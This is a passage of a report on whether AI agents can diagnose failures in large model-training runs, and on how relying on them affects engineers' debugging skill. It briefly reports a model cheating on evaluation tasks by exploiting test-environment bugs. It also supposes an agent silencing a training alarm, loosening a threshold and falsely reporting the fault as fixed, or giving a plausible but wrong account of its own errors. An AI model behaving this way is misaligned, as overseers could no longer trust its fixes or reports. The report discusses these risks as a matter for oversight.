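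Neither figure measures the diagnosis of training failures separately. A laboratory could automate much of its coding and analysis while engineers still diagnosed every unusual loss spike. Agents that were very good at diagnosing hangs would also barely change either figure, because hangs are a small part of research.

### Tests on known faults

There is no well-known public controlled test of agents on failures from large training runs. OpenAI has an internal test that comes fairly close. It uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced it in July, after OpenAI dropped an older test partly because some of its problems couldn't be solved under the test conditions.

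OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the newer model's score as 78.05 percent, which matches 32 out of 41. Because the sample has so few bugs, the success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 88 percent. OpenAI says the score is below its indicative threshold for "High" self-improvement capability and calls research debugging "not fully solved".

This is strong performance on hard problems, and an engineer with a puzzling run would do well to ask such a model. It is less clear how far this performance carries over to large runs. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the bugs stopped or damaged a training run, or how many were hardware faults. Every bug had a known solution, so the test presumably doesn't measure whether an agent can recognise a harmless anomaly and leave it alone. In a separate OpenAI test, agents try to speed up the training of a small language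 model on one processor. OpenAI cautions that success there doesn't show that an agent can operate pretraining runs at the largest scale.

Some benchmarks from outside machine-learning training examine how agents reach their answers:

| Benchmark | Faults | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) | 120 real incidents in 11 distributed systems | Agents must find the responsible code; 63% of reports have no usable internal stack trace |
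| *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) | 754 deliberately created cloud faults of 57 types | Every agent can query the same saved evidence |
| *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) | Faults in microservices, small programs that together form one service | Researchers compared 5,000 agent investigations with the path each fault had taken |

The last two found a similar weakness. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, agents could name the right component and type of fault without completing the evidence for it. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, they often found the source but couldn't reconstruct how the fault had spread between services, and when they failed, they had often left decisive evidence unused. A prototype that targeted the recurring mistakes raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so at least some of the weakness comes from how people set up the agents.

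The missing steps matter in a training run. If an agent correctly names g5 as the faulty processor, engineers can evict it, but they also need to know when the errors began and where they spread to decide which checkpoints are safe.

Agents can also satisfy a test without solving the problem. OpenAI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Sol cheated unusually often on METR's software tasks, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR therefore didn't consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. In a training run, an agent might similarly silence an alarm, perhaps by raising a timeout or loosening a threshold, and report the fault as fixed.

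None of these results shows how well agents handle faults that are new to them. The bugs in OpenAI's debugging test were old enough to have known solutions, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the model could have seen any of them in training. OpenAI ran into this problem in a security test, where Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given but recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI then used a second set of vulnerabilities, all disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Testing agents on a comparable set of recent training failures would be much more informative than a higher score on the 41 bugs.

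## What people could still diagnose if agents ran the training

Suppose agents wrote the training code, chose the settings and responded to alarms, while people only supervised. Without knowing what had gone wrong, people could still stop a run, which takes only permission and a command, and return to an earlier checkpoint. Before restarting, though, they would have to decide which checkpoint was sound and whether the same fault would recur, and both decisions depend at least partly on a diagnosis.

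### Choosing a checkpoint without knowing the cause

The latest checkpoint is the natural choice, but it may already contain the damage. If the run is deterministic, engineers can test the saved checkpoints against each other. They start a replay from each one, run it as far as the next, and compare the result with the saved copy bit by bit. Suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,200:

| Replay | Compared with the saved checkpoint |
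|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | Identical |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | Identical |
| 3,000 to 4,000 | Different |
| 4,000 to 5,000 | Identical |

Something went wrong between steps 3,000 and 4,000, so the last trustworthy checkpoint is at step 3,000. The final replay matches only because it started from damaged parameters and repeated the same correct arithmetic. At ten seconds per step, the four replays take about 11 hours.

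An engineer can do this without any idea of the cause, but an error that repeats exactly would match in every row.

Engineers will find it harder to judge whether it is safe to resume. It is safe if the fault was in a machine that is no longer part of the run. If the fault was a race condition in the code, the restarted run may get past the step where it failed and then fail again a week later, as happened with ByteDance's embedding race in a later run. Engineers who don't know which it was can still resume provisionally, keeping the old checkpoints and repeating the comparison at intervals.

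### What would remain of each kind of knowledge

The six kinds of knowledge that engineers used in past diagnoses would not survive equally well. The table is a judgement based on those cases, not a measurement:

| Knowledge | In textbooks and papers | In records and tools, if someone keeps them | Only in the memory of whoever ran the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| How optimisation behaves | The optimiser's formulas, known remedies | This run's normal gradient and activation sizes | A feel for which spikes this run recovers from |
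| How numbers are represented | Nearly all of it | Which format each operation uses | Very little |
| What the code is meant to compute | The mathematics of each layer | Source code and its history | Why the code departs from the obvious version |
| How machines and networks are laid out | General principles | Which rank ran on which machine | Which parts gave trouble without an alarm |
| What had changed and been tried | Almost nothing | Change logs, failed trials, old checkpoints | Ideas the team dropped, and why |
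| Which comparison separates two hypotheses | The logic of controlled experiments | Comparison tools, past cases | Practice in choosing the next test |

People would be least likely to lose their knowledge of number formats and most likely to lose track of what their team had already tried. If agents had run SmolLM3's trials, for instance, the only record of what those trials had and hadn't tested would be in the agents' logs.

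Working with agents can also lead people to write more down. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, found that they were turning unwritten knowledge into instructions and standards for their AI tools. But some kinds of knowledge get written down in a much more usable form than others. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) cites a study of 152 severe incidents in which engineers mitigated over 90 percent with set procedures, while the deeper knowledge of causes stayed in free-form reports that others couldn't directly reuse.

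*Diviner* (2026) describes a system that tries to make such reports reusable. For each reviewed incident, it stores the context, symptoms, cause, evidence that distinguished that cause from others, and remedy. An engineer can search for similar cases, but a similar case doesn't establish the cause of the current failure. ByteDance's defective processor and its embedding race both caused problems at different steps in different reruns, so a search on that symptom could return either.

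The last column of the table would change most. People who run the training take this knowledge with them when they leave. If agents ran it, people would never acquire the knowledge, and the agents might not keep it either. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) compares each of today's diagnostic agents to "a freshly hired on-call engineer for a single incident". It adds that an engineer who has seen a type of fault before recognises it and checks the likely cause directly, while a newcomer has to work from first principles.

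### One failure, three sets of evidence

A thought experiment can make the difference more concrete. It uses the facts of ByteDance's embedding race, but how the engineer fares is inferred.

An engineer knows PyTorch and distributed training well but has never operated this run. Agents wrote the surrounding code and handled every earlier alarm. The loss has begun to diverge, and the agents have failed to fix it. The cause is the race in the embedding-gradient kernel, which damages a few rows at step 3080, one step before the loss first changes.

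An engineer who is new to the system and has only the raw logs can see the loss, the gradient norm, the settings and each rank's messages. None of these shows when the damage began. The engineer stops the job and restarts from the checkpoint at step 3000, which happens to be sound, but the trouble reappears at a different step. That pattern suggests an intermittently faulty processor, so the engineer may spend days testing and evicting healthy machines. The engineer would probably do no better than ByteDance's experts, who made no progress in five days even though they knew their system and could run experiments on it.

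**An agent's written account.** Suppose the agent reports that it replaced the attention kernel, that three reruns were then normal, and that the old attention kernel was therefore at fault. Every observation in the report could be true and the conclusion still wrong, because swapping kernels can hide a race. If the race would still appear in 20 percent of reruns after the replacement, the chance of three clean ones is

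$$0.8^3 \approx 51\%$$

The account saves the engineer from repeating work, but it also gives them a plausible wrong answer. A better account would include the token numbers that went into the suspect kernel and a short program that runs the kernel on them, so the engineer could check the claim without trusting the agent's reasoning.

With **a replayable checkpoint and an independent reference run**, the engineer restores step 3000 in both runs and records fingerprints as they proceed. At the speed assumed earlier for OpGuard, reaching step 3081 takes about 17 minutes. The race may not occur on the first attempt. If it occurs in one replay in ten, catching it takes about three hours on average. Zhou and colleagues point out that the faulty run doesn't have to be repeatable, as long as the tool records one run in which the fault occurs.

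The first mismatch is now in the embedding gradient on one rank. It could still come from a defective processor, so the engineer runs the kernel by itself on several machines, using the saved token numbers and setting every incoming gradient to 1 to rule out rounding. Sums of small whole numbers are exact in any order, so a token that occurs five times must give exactly 5. If several machines occasionally give 4, the code is at fault. The kernel's timing is different outside the full run, so the error may take many repeats to appear.

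| | Raw logs | Agent's account | Replay and reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choose a sound checkpoint | Only by luck | If the account dates the damage correctly | Yes, once a replay catches the race |
| Find the cause | Very unlikely | If it includes tests that the engineer can repeat | Likely |
| Probable time | Days, perhaps without success | Under an hour, or days if it misleads | Several hours |

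In the third condition, an engineer who has never operated the run will take somewhat longer but can probably still diagnose the failure. The diagnosis still depends heavily on general knowledge, because the engineer has to know that gradients for repeated tokens should be summed, that a race condition can look like a faulty processor, and that whole numbers avoid rounding. Engineers at ByteDance likewise told Zhou and colleagues that the first difference is usually enough because they can work out the rest from their expertise.

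Someone also has to prepare this evidence before the failure. A large replay takes many processors, and a smaller one can miss the fault. ByteDance once replayed a 1,024-machine run on 512 machines and could not reproduce the error because the faulty machine was not among them. If the agent that wrote the code also writes the reference version, both may contain the same mistake.

### Would better records or outside specialists be enough?

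One reason for optimism is that agents may keep better records than tired people do. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a company where on-call engineers are supposed to update the written procedures after an incident, but nobody enforces this and active problems come first. In its eight-week trial, an agent drafted the updates and engineers reviewed them. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on network operations, claims that structured procedures preserve knowledge that only senior engineers used to have, and that automation avoids the inconsistency caused by fatigue. A more diligent record-keeper might have included the machine names that BigScience's logs left out.

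Agents would probably keep more complete records, but these could still be wrong. An agent that misunderstands a failure will describe the wrong explanation as neatly as it would the right one, and if it caused the failure, its account may contain the same error as its code. There is little public evidence on how accurately agents describe their own mistakes, so this is a reason for caution rather than an established finding. An independent check should rest on evidence the agent can't edit, such as raw measurements stored elsewhere or a replay that someone else starts. A second copy of the same model is a weaker check because it may make the same mistake.

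Engineers also rely on tools they don't fully understand, and they usually manage. For example, OpenAI's engineers hadn't expected Rockset to use the library that caused most of its crashes, yet they found the 18-year-old bug in it. People can evidently learn about an unfamiliar component when they need to.

But they knew their own service well. Bronson explains that it threw exceptions unusually often when overloaded and interrupted itself unusually often to measure processor time. Earlier that year, the team had also changed the code that handled those interruptions so that it used more stack memory, and no crashes of this kind had occurred before that change. These facts explained why such an old bug had suddenly become visible. The investigation would have been much harder for an engineer who had to learn about both the library and the service along the way. People can manage without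 knowing one layer, but if agents build and run every layer, people may be unfamiliar with all of them.

Outside specialists could fill some of the gaps, and they might even see more rare failures than any one team does. They would do best with a replayable checkpoint, since they'd be in much the same position as the engineer in the thought experiment. But calling in specialists works only as long as some organisation still trains them. At Meta, a few engineers became experts on hangs by dealing with them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes a similar concern from Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, that the people who monitor an automated system may be relying on skills they gained by running it manually, which later generations can't be expected to have.

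### Experiments on debugging skill

No published experiment seems to have tested how using agents affects people's ability to diagnose failures in large training runs. The closest evidence comes from ordinary programming.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic that asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution, but it didn't make them significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, though the paper calls it 17 percent and Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50 percent with the assistant and 67 percent without.

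The gap was largest on debugging questions, though the researchers hadn't planned to break the results down that way. They suggest that people learned to debug by making mistakes and fixing them. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer who had it.

Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four people who repeatedly had it find or check their errors averaged 24 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

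Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closer to testing diagnosis. Their 35 participants, from students to professional developers, wrote one short program by themselves and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted faults in both, and in a third program that the participants had never seen:

| Program | Planted faults found | Average time | Marked places that were not faults |
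|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the model | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The share of faults that people missed was almost three times as large in unfamiliar code as in their own, and they blamed correct code about five times as often. The comparison isn't exact, because the unfamiliar program had five faults and the others had four. An engineer called in to diagnose a run that agents had built would be in a situation closest to the one in the last row.

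The model also saved participants about ten minutes of writing, while they spent only about half a minute longer looking for faults. That is worthwhile for small programs that rarely fail, but less so if a missed fault could ruin weeks of training. Participants weren't always aware of the difference, either. Of the 33 who rated their understanding, 18 gave the same rating to both of the programs they had written.

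Coding agents, which edit the program directly, may have a larger effect than chat assistants. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small web game. Those with an agent produced better first versions than those with a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game with only the chatbot, the agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. Among students with equally good first versions, those who had used the agent did worse. In both groups, students who already knew more web programming tended to understand their code better.

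The loss may last longer than a session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI scored higher on the programming task than those who didn't, but remembered less of their work, both immediately and at a later test. At the later test, 41 percent of the students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of code they had submitted, compared with 4 percent of the others.

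This evidence comes from settings unlike a training run. The tasks were short, most had a single correct result that a simple test could check, and none involved thousands of machines. Most of the participants were learning or writing something new, whereas today's training engineers already know how to diagnose failures. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the loss of an existing skill "deskilling" and the failure to acquire one "never-skilling". The programming experiments are mainly evidence for never-skilling, which would affect the next generation of training engineers more than the current one.

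The best-known evidence on whether experts lose skill when they stop practising comes from medicine, and it is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. But the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and related measures didn't fall significantly.

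### A test with planted faults

An organisation doesn't have to wait for better studies to find out what its own engineers can do. It could hide faults in a small copy of its training system and ask them to diagnose what happens. The copy might train a small model on 16 or 64 processors, with the same software and the same kinds of parallelism as the real run. Someone who won't take part in the diagnosis would plant the faults, for example:

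- a rank that skips a gradient exchange when it sees a certain batch
- identical random seeds on two tensor-parallel ranks
- an optimiser step counter that resets when training resumes
- a processor that occasionally returns a wrong product, imitated in software
- a harmless change in the order of addition, which needs no repair

Some sessions should contain no fault, because people who know something is wrong will search harder than they would on an ordinary night. Each engineer would work on some faults with the agent and on others without it. Faults that one engineer handles with the agent would go to another engineer without it, so that neither condition gets the easier ones.

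Three separate scores matter:

| Score | How to judge it | Why the other scores don't replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | From the first alarm to a decision | A quick decision may be wrong |
| Correct cause | The engineer predicts what will happen when one thing changes, and it does | A restart can work without a diagnosis |
| Safe decision | The engineer stops when necessary and resumes from a sound checkpoint without the fault | An engineer can name the cause and still resume from damaged parameters |

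The safety score should also count discarded work. Otherwise, an engineer who always returned to the oldest checkpoint would score well without judging anything.

The test without the agent is needed because good assisted work can hide weak skills. Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one learned from the work and the other just handed it to the AI. If an organisation's scores with the agent stay high from year to year while its scores without the agent fall, its engineers are becoming dependent on the agent. That may be acceptable for routine faults, but the organisation would need another way to handle failures that the agent can't explain.

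In a further round, the engineers could receive the raw evidence and an agent's well-written but wrong account. This would test whether they can check an agent's conclusion, which is probably the skill they'd need most if agents ran the training.

A single round would give only a rough result. If engineers identified 9 of 12 faults, their true success rate on similar faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 91 percent. Organisers also need new faults each time, since a fault that everyone discussed last year tests memory more than diagnosis. And a small copy can't reproduce failures that occur only with thousands of machines, so a good score on 64 processors wouldn't show whether the engineers could diagnose them.
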